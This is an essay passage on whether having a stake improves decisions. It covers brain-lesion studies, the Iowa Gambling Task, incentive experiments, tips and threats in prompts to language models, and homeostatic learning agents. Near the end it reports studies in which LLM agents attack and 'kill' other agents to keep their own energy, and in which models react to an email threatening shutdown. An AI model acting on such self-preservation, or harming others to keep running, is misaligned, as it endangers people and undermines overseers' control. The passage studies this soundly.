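In all of these tests, the researchers stated the amounts, delays and odds. Patients with amnesia do much worse on the Iowa Gambling Task, where they have to discover the payoffs. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced the task in 1994 to imitate real decisions. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

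| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five losses of $150 to $350, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five losses of $25 to $75, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One loss of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first, and deck B has no loss until its ninth card. Healthy players usually start by favouring these decks, then move to C and D between their 20th and 40th cards.

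Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016) report in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour* that K.C. never came to prefer the good decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. He slightly favoured short-term gains, which might suggest that he was impulsive. The researchers therefore also gave him the Toronto Gambling Task, which tests for impulsiveness and risk-taking separately and doesn't require the player to remember earlier outcomes. He showed neither tendency, so his trouble with the decks was probably a failure to learn. Three studies published between 2006 and 2010 had also found that people with poor episodic memory do badly on the Iowa task.

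A player of the Iowa task can choose well by tracking the average result for each deck, without remembering any particular card. These four running averages could serve the same purpose as the count of sounds in the tiger problem. Someone else could have kept them on paper for K.C., who would presumably have used them well, since he chose normally whenever someone told him the payoffs. A simple reinforcement learner can also keep such averages without storing individual events. The failure shows that human brains rely on the hippocampus, or on memory systems near it, to learn these values within a hundred cards.

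Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*. They gave seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people two tests of patience. One used the usual questions about hypothetical money. In the other, people chose between seeing a photograph immediately with black lines across it and waiting up to 25 seconds to see it clearly. They sat through any wait they had chosen and looked at the photograph before choosing again.

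The patients answered the money questions normally. With the photographs, they kept choosing to wait even as the waits grew longer, whereas healthy people became less willing to. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer questions about money from values they already hold, but in the photograph test they have to work out what a wait is worth as they go along.

This explains most of the difference between the tasks. K.C. had learned about money before his accident and kept enough of that general knowledge to value options that someone described to him, but he had no such knowledge of deck B. Players in the Iowa task also have to estimate for themselves how often a deck will lose them money before they can say what it is worth.

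Imagining the future can still change how people value stated options. In *The medial temporal lobes are critical for reward-based decision making*, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) had people imagine spending a later reward, such as $54 at a bar in a month's time, before choosing whether to wait for it. This made healthy people more willing to wait but did not affect people with amnesia, who chose normally when they had not done the exercise. In a letter published the same year, *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, the team adds that the scenes the patients imagined had very little detail. In healthy people, the more perceptual detail a scene contained, the more their choices shifted.

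Kwan, Craver and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, but most of their patients did become more willing to wait for a later reward. They had asked people to think about real plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, and a patient may know that the party matters to him without being able to picture it. Palombo and colleagues call this an intriguing possibility but note that Kwan's team did not check what the patients were thinking. On either account, imagining the future can make a later reward more attractive, but people can value the reward without imagining it.

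### Somatic markers

Damasio's interest in how people make decisions began with a patient known as EVR, whose case Colombetti (2008) retells in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*. EVR was a successful accountant until age 35, when surgeons operated on a brain tumour and removed his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He then ignored his family's warnings, put all his money into a business with a man of questionable reputation, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs and two marriages. He could take hours to choose a restaurant because he went over each one's seating plan, menu and management.

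EVR did well on tests of intelligence and memory. He also understood complicated financial matters and gave sensible answers to questions about social and moral problems.

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio argued that EVR reasoned without the bodily reactions that normally help people decide. A person who loses money on a reckless deal feels the loss physically, perhaps as a tightening of the stomach. When a similar deal comes up later, some of that reaction returns and marks the deal as bad before she has weighed its costs and benefits. Damasio called these reactions somatic (bodily) markers. They may be unconscious, and the brain may simulate them without any change in the body. On this hypothesis, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex prevents the reactions from returning. The hypothesis is the best-known scientific argument that good decisions depend on feeling, and Damasio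 has since applied related ideas to machines.

Results from the Iowa task seemed to confirm this idea. Players with ventromedial damage began like healthy players but never settled on the good decks, and they finished with a loss. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both groups reacted after winning or losing. Healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they chose a card, especially from a bad deck, but the patients did not.

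In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which the Iowa group stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about the decks. Healthy players had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain how the decks differed by about the 80th. Even before they reported a hunch, they had begun to avoid the bad decks and to sweat when about to choose from them. Several patients eventually worked out which decks were bad, but they still didn't sweat before choosing from them and still chose badly.

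Those patients could predict the outcomes of the decks and say which ones were better, but they failed to act on what they knew. Colombetti suggests that such patients may be able to say what someone ought to do but lack the drive to do it themselves. If so, EVR could have given other people good financial advice even while he was ruining his own finances.

### Do players need the body's warning?

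In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim about healthy players. They repeated the game but asked more detailed questions, first after the 20th card and then after every ten cards. By the 20th card, healthy players could already judge fairly accurately what each deck would bring. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. When people already know which decks are good, that knowledge can explain their good choices without an unconscious bodily warning.

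Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was about emotional signals and did not include the claim that players lacked conscious knowledge. They argued that Maia and McClelland's result supported their view, since it showed again that people can know the right choice and not make it. Maia and McClelland had neither tested patients nor measured skin conductance. Bechara and colleagues asked why, if knowledge of the decks causes the sweating, the patients who had that knowledge didn't sweat.

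This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but the 1997 experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appeared. The experiment seemed to show that the body guided people before they knew anything, but Maia and McClelland's questions made that much less likely.

Maia and McClelland offered another explanation for the patients' choices. Decks A and B pay well at the start, so a player has to give up a preference that the early cards rewarded, and some people with ventromedial damage find this difficult. Bechara and colleagues replied that the patients did leave a bad deck after a loss but came back to it sooner and more often than healthy players. They also argued that giving up a rewarded choice requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. But if every signal that changes behaviour counts as a somatic marker, hardly any result could refute the hypothesis.

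In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the rival explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks produced losses early and players had no reason to start out preferring them. People with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people. Their brain damage was the same whichever way the cards were arranged, so this is the strongest evidence against reading the original result as a general inability to choose well without bodily markers.

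### Colombetti's two hypotheses

Colombetti argues that the name "somatic marker hypothesis" covers two separate claims. The general claim is that people need bodily markers to have preferences at all, so someone without them should dither, as EVR did over restaurants. The specific claim is that markers make people consider long-term results, so someone without them should make rash choices, such as EVR's business partnership.

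The Iowa task can't test the specific claim, because no choice in it trades a gain now for a loss later. On average, a card from deck A or B wins $100 and loses $125, a net loss of $25, while a card from deck C or D wins $50 and loses $25, a net gain of $25. A player who cares only about the next card should therefore also choose C and D.

A simpler possible explanation is that the sweating reflects how much money players are about to win or lose. In the original game, the bad decks had both the largest wins and the largest losses. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger sums, and healthy players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks.

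Delay discounting is a better test of farsightedness, and Colombetti recommends it. People with ventromedial damage discount later rewards steeply, according to *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*. This supports the view that the damage makes people shortsighted, but it doesn't show that missing bodily signals are the cause. Being unable to imagine the future doesn't explain the steep discounting very well either, since K.C. couldn't imagine the future and still discounted normally.

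The general claim faces different problems. Patients who keep choosing decks A and B evidently have preferences. People with damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, do not sweat after a win or a loss, and they too keep choosing the bad decks. In one study, people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that disrupts the nerves controlling the heart, sweat glands and other organs, did better than healthy players. In another, people with spinal cord injuries did as well as healthy players.

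Damasio can answer that the brain may simulate bodily reactions that the body no longer produces. That may be true, but Colombetti objects that a definition broad enough to include simulated reactions makes the claim almost impossible to test. Such a definition also makes a living body less important to the argument. If a simulated reaction can mark an option as bad, a machine might do the same with an internal signal, and whether the machine felt anything would be a separate question.

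### Betting with known odds

The Iowa task mixes learning with choosing, so a gamble with known odds shows more clearly how brain damage affects the choice itself. Clark and colleagues (2008), in *Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making*, used a game with ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a token. The player guesses the colour of the box with the token, then bets some points on the guess. Red is a much safer guess when nine boxes are red than when six are.

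People with ventromedial damage judged the odds as well as healthy people but bet more, whatever the odds. People with damage to the insula, a region that helps the brain monitor the body, also judged the odds correctly, but they failed to adjust their bets to the odds and went bankrupt more often.

A large bet can be reasonable in this game, because betting more on the likelier colour raises a player's average gain. If she has 100 points and bets 50, she gains 10 points on average when the boxes are six to four, and 40 when they are nine to one. A bet of 90 would gain 18 and 72. A player who cared only about her average score on the next bet should therefore bet as much as the rules allow. Caution makes sense if she also wants to avoid losing nearly everything, and deciding how much that matters is part of valuing.

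Bechara and colleagues themselves note that people with ventromedial damage make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks, because emotion can also make decisions worse. The insula result supports Damasio better. Those patients knew that nine to one was safer than six to four, but this knowledge no longer determined how much they risked. The location of the damage suggests that signals about the body are involved in connecting the odds to the size of the bet.

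### How far the evidence applies to machines

The groups in these studies are small because such injuries are rare. Patt and colleagues calculated that with six patients and 14 healthy people, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.26 standard deviations. Researchers who report that people with amnesia choose normally have therefore ruled out a large impairment, but they could have missed a moderate one.

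The injuries also affect more than one ability. K.C. had damage well beyond the hippocampus, and some of the patients in the Boston studies by Patt and colleagues had damage to the amygdala or other areas. Ventromedial damage can likewise affect memory as well as feeling. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* describes 12 people with such damage, seven of whom did poorly on a test of long-term memory. Most of the 12 also had trouble remembering past events and imagining future ones. Not everyone with this kind of injury, then, has memory scores as good as EVR's.

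A larger difficulty is that K.C. could remember his own life for about 30 years before his injury. His choices show that a person can keep their values after losing those memories. Similarly, a trained network that engineers freeze keeps what it learned from examples it can't retrieve. But K.C.'s choices don't show that he could have acquired his values without episodic memory.

People injured in childhood are better evidence on that point. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus. They had severe trouble remembering the events of daily life, but they attended ordinary schools, learned to speak, read and write, and had factual knowledge in or near the normal range. People can evidently build up a lot of general knowledge with very poor memory for events. But these children still had bodies, parents and things they wanted,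 so we can't infer from their case what a system could learn with none of these.

The injuries did not take away anyone's stake in what happened, either. EVR still needed food and shelter, and he had savings, a career and a marriage to lose. He lost all three, although he could explain how a sensible person would have kept them.

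## Experiments that change what is at stake, in people and in language models

Because EVR had brain damage, his case can't show what a stake does for a healthy person. Economists can study that more directly by offering some people more money than others for a right answer.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes for 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus on offer, then two questions of a different kind for which a correct answer could earn either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130), depending on the session. The students' median income was 12,000 shillings a month. The laboratory never deceives its participants, and the instructions stressed that the money was real.

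One of the questions was about screening for breast cancer. One percent of women screened at age 40 have the disease. The test is positive for 80 percent of women who have it and for 9.6 percent of women who don't. The student had to say how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

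Most people's answers are much too high because they neglect how rare the disease is, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

The other questions tested three more biases. The Cognitive Reflection Test has tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Anchoring is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and here the number came from the student's phone number and year of birth.

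| Task | No bonus | Small bonus | Very large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% correct | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule about numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule about under-age drinkers | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| Anchoring: shift in the estimate per point of anchor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

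Students who could win the large bonus spent 39 percent longer on each question than those who could win the small one, so they were evidently trying harder. But only their gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The results rule out a gain of more than about four percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible on the two more familiar versions. The comparison with no bonus is weaker evidence because everyone answered the unpaid questions first.

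Enke and colleagues think that effort helps people distrust a gut feeling but doesn't teach them a method they don't know. An extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. The wording of the question affected accuracy far more than the size of the bonus did. With the small bonus, 19 percent of students solved the card task about numbers and colours, while 59 percent solved the one about drinkers in a bar, which has the same logic. A simple program that applies Bayes's rule would get the cancer question right without any stake in the outcome.

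The result surprised specialists. Sixty-eight researchers and students with a background in experimental economics had predicted that each step up in pay would raise performance by about 25 percent. But the result fits a 1999 survey of 74 experiments, in which Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found that incentives often improve performance on tasks that depend on effort, such as memorising, but that higher pay alone had never reliably eliminated irrational choices.

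### Choices under high stakes

People choose more cautiously between gambles when large amounts of real money are at stake. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered about 200 people a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. When they multiplied the real prizes by 20 or more, people chose the safer lottery more often, but multiplying imaginary prizes had almost no effect. Critics objected that the order of the questions could explain the change, so Holt and Laury repeated the experiment without that problem in 2005 and again found that high real stakes made people more cautious.

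Everyone could see the printed odds, so the larger stake affected how people valued the outcomes rather than how they predicted them. People who only imagined large prizes did not anticipate how cautious real ones would make them. This is evidence that a person with nothing at stake can misjudge what someone with a lot at stake would choose. It doesn't show that the cautious choice is better, since that depends on how much the person can afford to lose.

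Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. In *Large stakes and big mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues asked 87 people in rural India to play six games that required memory, creativity or a steady hand. Each person could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and 400 rupees was nearly a month's average spending per person. People playing for 400 rupees did worst, while those playing for 4 or 40 rupees did about equally well.

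The team then offered 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology up to $30 or $300 for each of two short tasks. The larger sum made them faster at pressing two keys in turn but worse at finding numbers that add up to ten. One explanation is that pressure makes people consciously control skills that work better automatically. Students in an experiment at the University of Chicago solved fewer anagrams in front of an audience than in private, although the pay was the same.

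These are small experiments, and the harm may depend on who is playing. *The roles of selection and practice* (2024) used a similar design and found that a large reward raised average performance when people had practised the task or chosen it themselves. A dam engineer has usually both practised her work and chosen it, so high stakes on the night of a storm may harm her performance less than a beginner's, though neither study tested anyone in a job like hers.

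### A friend's problem and one's own

People often give their friends better advice than they give themselves. In 2014 the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested this in three experiments with 693 people. They asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a close friend's partner had been unfaithful, and then to think about what might happen next. The researchers counted reasoning as wise if people recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered others' points of view, and allowed for compromise and change.

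People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own. But the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to think about their own problem as an observer would. It was still their own relationship, so they had as much to lose as before. Adam Smith's impartial spectator was a similar remedy. The experiment suggests that people reason less wisely when they look at a problem only from the inside, and that they can correct this without giving up their stake.

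Alex Huynh and colleagues found the same gap in 2017 among 623 people, except in those who most valued the pursuit of virtue. Both teams measured, by a particular standard, the quality of the reasoning people said they would use about a conflict. Neither team followed real couples to find out whose advice worked, so the results don't show how accurate anyone's predictions were.

### Answering for a forecast

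A forecaster may also have a reputation to protect. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that it improves thinking only under certain conditions. Accountability works best when people learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose opinions they don't know. People tend to agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

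Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that people think more carefully when they must answer for how they reached a decision than when they must answer for its outcome. An outcome depends partly on luck, as it did for the engineers at Wivenhoe, and fear of a bad one can make people stick with a failing plan in the hope that it will prove them right.

Results differed in a later forecasting tournament, which Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable over ten months for the accuracy of their forecasts, for how well their reasoning followed guidelines, for both, or for neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group, who were accountable for neither. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time.

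Forecasters under process accountability, who had to explain their reasoning, shared knowledge that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Those accountable for both process and outcomes gained some of the benefits of each.

The tournament's results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because it lasted ten months, while many of the experiments were over in an hour. Questions kept resolving during the tournament, so a forecaster who cared about accuracy could learn which of her habits worked. The benefit may therefore come as much from learning from this feedback as from fear of a bad score.

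### Markets with and without money

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 66 cents amounts to a forecast of about 66 percent. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so these markets are a natural place to test whether having something to lose improves forecasts.

In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared two prediction markets, TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, on 208 games of American football. The markets were about equally accurate, and on each of them the favourite won about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggested that real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but that play money offsets this by giving more weight to traders with a good record. Traders can get rich in play money only by having been right, whereas a foolish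 trader can bring real money from elsewhere.

Money may matter more for subjects that few people study for fun than for football, which fans follow anyway. E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz found in 2006 that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. Many play-money traders still care how well they forecast, because they want a high place in the rankings. Comparing the two kinds of market shows that people can forecast well without risking money, but it can't show what they would do if they didn't care at all.

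### Tips and threats to language models

Users have offered language models bonuses, though a model can't spend money. In 2023 Cheng Li and colleagues reported that sentences such as "This is very important to my career" improved the answers of several models. The relative gain averaged 8 percent on one collection of tasks and 115 percent on another, though a relative gain can look large when the starting score is low. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, later said that models tend to do better if you threaten them.

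Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested such claims on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65 percent, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, another hard test. Each model answered each question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions to it. These included offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy.

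None of the additions to the prompt helped reliably. On GPQA Diamond, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and most effects were small. On MMLU-Pro, 10 of 40 were significant. The largest improvement, almost 10 percentage points, came from a story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar payment, but only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some individual questions became up to 36 points easier and others up to 35 points harder, and nothing indicated in advance which questions would become easier or harder.

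One addition to the prompt was written as an email between two of the researchers, warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models did much worse on MMLU-Pro with this prompt because they often responded to the email instead of answering the question.

Newer models have given similar results. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. Average accuracy was 68.1 percent when the prompt said there was no pay and 68.6 percent when it promised 50 cents per correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026),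 encouraging sentences raised accuracy by about 2 percent and angry ones lowered it by about 0.1 percent.

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by saying that a language model cannot adjust its effort and always works at its maximum. This goes too far, because a model that reasons before it answers can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning, though their limit on the length of answers left little room for that. Other experiments have found that simply asking a model to try harder can improve its writing.

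A promised reward or a threat can also change a model's behavior without improving it. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to record facts about people from short texts and say so when a text did not contain the answer. It gave an unsupported occupation in 17.0 percent of cases. Adding a sentence that offered money for definite answers raised this to 29.3 percent, and adding a threat to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7 percent. A clerk who fears that "I don't know" will count against her might also guess more. Hiding the people's names stopped the model from inventing occupations.

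Promising a model money can change its rating of its own motivation more than it changes its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B's rating of its own motivation rose from about 81 to 85 when the prompt promised money, while the quality of its work fell slightly.

### What a model ranks highly and what it works for

These experiments may have offered models the wrong things. A model has no use for dollars, but it might work harder for an outcome it prefers. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They used these choices to calculate a ranking of outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices on average.

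They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the results in pairs without knowing which outcome the writer had seen.

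If the preferences motivated the models, the entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time against entries without one. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2 percent. The appeals for effort made most texts longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts, so length may explain part of the gain from those appeals.

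This separates valuing from acting more clearly than the tests with tips. A model can rank outcomes consistently without putting more effort into bringing about the ones it ranks highly. People with ventromedial damage sometimes show a similar gap, though the cause may differ.

In one comparison, the models did worse when winning would have funded something generally harmful. Their entries beat entries from a competition with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. An outcome can therefore affect a model's work, perhaps when training has taught the model to respond to that kind of outcome.

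### Agents that act to stay alive

Some agents seem to act on a stake that nobody told them to care about. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world based on *Sugarscape*, a 1996 model of competition for resources. The agents searched a 30-by-30 grid for energy. Moving used two units of energy and staying still used one. An agent could also reproduce, share energy with its neighbours, or attack them and take theirs. Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents to survive, but they did tell them that an agent without energy would "die" and that it could "attack and kill" others.

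In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and those running on two Gemini models attacked in half. One attacker messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials.

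In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, GPT-4o and three smaller models obeyed in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. An agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure, so refusing isn't clear evidence that an agent values its life above the task.

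Masumori and Ikegami call these results evidence of genuine survival instincts, and suggest that the instincts came from human writing. People often write about danger, scarcity and staying alive, and a model that learns to predict this writing learns how people reason in such situations. The model may have acquired a drive, which should guide its behaviour across different situations, or a set of patterns that certain words and scenes trigger.

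Several details favour learned patterns over a drive to survive. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 percent. The rules were the same, and an agent still died without energy, so a drive to survive should have remained. Masumori and Ikegami instead take the drop to mean that the original attacks were more than game-playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the scarcity trials but walked into the poison every time, which is hard to explain by a general wish to live. However, the percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

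Responses to threats follow a similar pattern. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. In one pointless threat, someone demands $100 and promises to bake nine loaves of very salty bread if refused. The researchers attribute this behavior to the texts that models learn from, in which people rarely make pointless threats and a threat usually concerns something the victim wants to avoid. A model that has learned this regularity may respond to the form of a threat even when it has no reason to avoid the threatened outcome.

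On Christian List's view, a pattern could still count as a goal if it guided behaviour in a wide enough range of situations. Researchers could test its range by keeping the simulated world's rules but removing the words for death and killing, so that an agent at zero stops receiving turns and no instruction mentions dying. Masumori and Ikegami partly did this in preliminary trials. Replacing "kill" with "eliminate" or leaving it out made little difference, but they kept the word "die". An attack does the same damage to others on the network whether it comes from a pattern or a drive, but the remedies may differ. Rewording the instructions might be enough to stop a pattern, while a drive would probably require a change in training.

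### What a stake made of words can test

None of these models gained or lost anything from its answers. Nobody paid the trillion dollars, and when an agent died in the simulation, a program stopped prompting the model for that agent's moves, but the model kept running. These stakes were all stipulated, so their failure to improve reasoning doesn't show that an endogenous stake would also fail.

The students in Nairobi also had only words on a screen while answering. The words affected them because they wanted money and had good reason to believe they would get it. A model that reads about a tip may lack both the desire and the belief. Zhou and Ackerman addressed part of this problem by offering each model outcomes it had already ranked highly, but the models had little reason to believe that the sponsor existed.

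Making a threat true would not be enough to fix the experiment. If a company really did delete any model that failed its test, a model with frozen weights would still receive the same text as if the threat were a bluff, so it would give the same range of answers. The truth of the threat could affect the answers only if the model had other evidence for it, or if the results of earlier tests had changed the system. Training on reward changes the system this way, and it works whether or not the model expected the reward.

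Experiments that only describe stakes to a model can still show how sensitive it is to talk of rewards and punishments. This is useful to know when using a model as an annotator, because threatening it with dismissal may lead it to guess more. To test the effect of a stake of the learner's own, researchers would need to compare two learners with the same information and scoring, only one of which would stop working if it failed.

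## Artificial learners built with needs of their own

Some researchers have built learners that must maintain an internal condition, such as a supply of energy. These learners come closer to having a stake of their own than a language model that reads about a billion-dollar payment. How close they come depends on whether they must meet the need to keep working properly or the need only affects their score.

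### Reward as relief from a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the state of an animal's body instead. Variables such as temperature and blood sugar each have a set point, which is the value the body tries to maintain. The animal's drive is the distance of these variables from their set points, and its reward is the fall in drive:

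$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m} \qquad\qquad r = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Here *hᵢ* is the current value of a variable, *hᵢ\** is its set point, and *m* and *n* control how steeply the drive grows. When there is only one need, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the variable's distance from its set point.

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100, in invented units, and its drive is the square of its distance from that point. A piece of food adds 4. If the animal is at 90, eating lowers its drive from 100 to 36, so the food is worth 64. At 96, eating lowers the drive from 16 to 0, so the food is worth 16. At 100, the animal would overshoot and its drive would rise from 0 to 16, so eating would be a punishment of 16. If the drive were the plain distance, the food would be worth 4 at both 90 and 96. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make *n* larger than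 *m*, so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal.

They also proved that an animal seeking this kind of reward will keep its body stable, as long as it values later rewards less than earlier ones. With a discount *γ*, the total over discrete steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The starting drive *D₀* is fixed, so the animal gets the most reward by keeping its later drive low. Without discounting, only the first and last values of the drive would matter, so an animal could go hungry for a week and lose no reward, provided it survived and ate well at the end.

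An animal can also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals the same signal each day before injecting them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the signal alone, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response from changes in drive alone.

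On this theory, the brain uses signals such as taste to estimate how much good a meal will do before digestion has finished. That could explain why hungry rats will work for saccharin. It also means that an animal whose estimates are wrong can pursue reward and still fail to meet its needs.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains where the numbers in *U* might come from. But the simulated bodies were variables in a program, and their needs were objectives modelled on a body's, which an engineer could assign to any learner. A simulated agent whose energy strays far from 100 gets a low score, but its learning algorithm works as well as before.

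### A digit classifier that regulates its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, similarly criticized earlier "homeostatic" networks, whose designers had set them to keep arbitrary values within a range. They tried to build a network whose functioning would depend on the objects it classified. Antonio Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, had suggested with Kingson Man in 2019 that machines with something like feelings might adapt better to change.

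The network learns to recognise handwritten digits. After each image, training adjusts its weights, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the adjustments. A low rate makes the network slow to correct itself, and a high rate makes it overreact to single images. The digits 5 to 9 can raise the network's learning rate, and the digits 0 to 4 can lower it. At regular intervals the network either accepts the current digit and its effect on the rate, or rejects the digit and keeps its present rate. Man and colleagues compare this to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and sometimes needs a drink of one or the other.

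Suppose the network's learning rate is 0.005 and changes in steps of 0.0005. An image arrives that the network classifies as a 7, so accepting it would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program simulates both choices by training one copy of the network at 0.0055 and another at 0.005, each for one pass over the last 100 images and their correct labels. It then counts how many of the 100 each copy classifies correctly. If the copy trained at 0.0055 gets 88 right and the other gets 85, the network accepts the 7 and its rate becomes 0.0055. If the scores were equal, it would reject the digit. The next image might be a 3, and the program would then compare keeping the rate at 0.0055 with lowering it to 0.005.

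To simulate a changing world, Man and colleagues swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits. If 0 and 9 were swapped, for example, every image of a 0 was then labeled "nine" and every image of a 9 was labeled "zero". They compared the self-regulating network with one whose rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly, and ran each 20 times.

When no labels changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate and the self-regulating network was slightly worse. The gap stayed small up to about 10 label swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The randomly wandering rate gave very uneven results. The same pattern appeared with a second dataset of clothing images.

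In another test, calm periods alternated with stormy ones, in which labels changed often. The self-regulating network had the best average accuracy. It raised its learning rate quickly when a stormy period began but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have made it less accurate in the calm periods. It may have kept the rate high partly because it tests each simulated version on images that version has just practised on, which probably favours faster learners even when nothing has changed.

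### Did vulnerability cause the gain?

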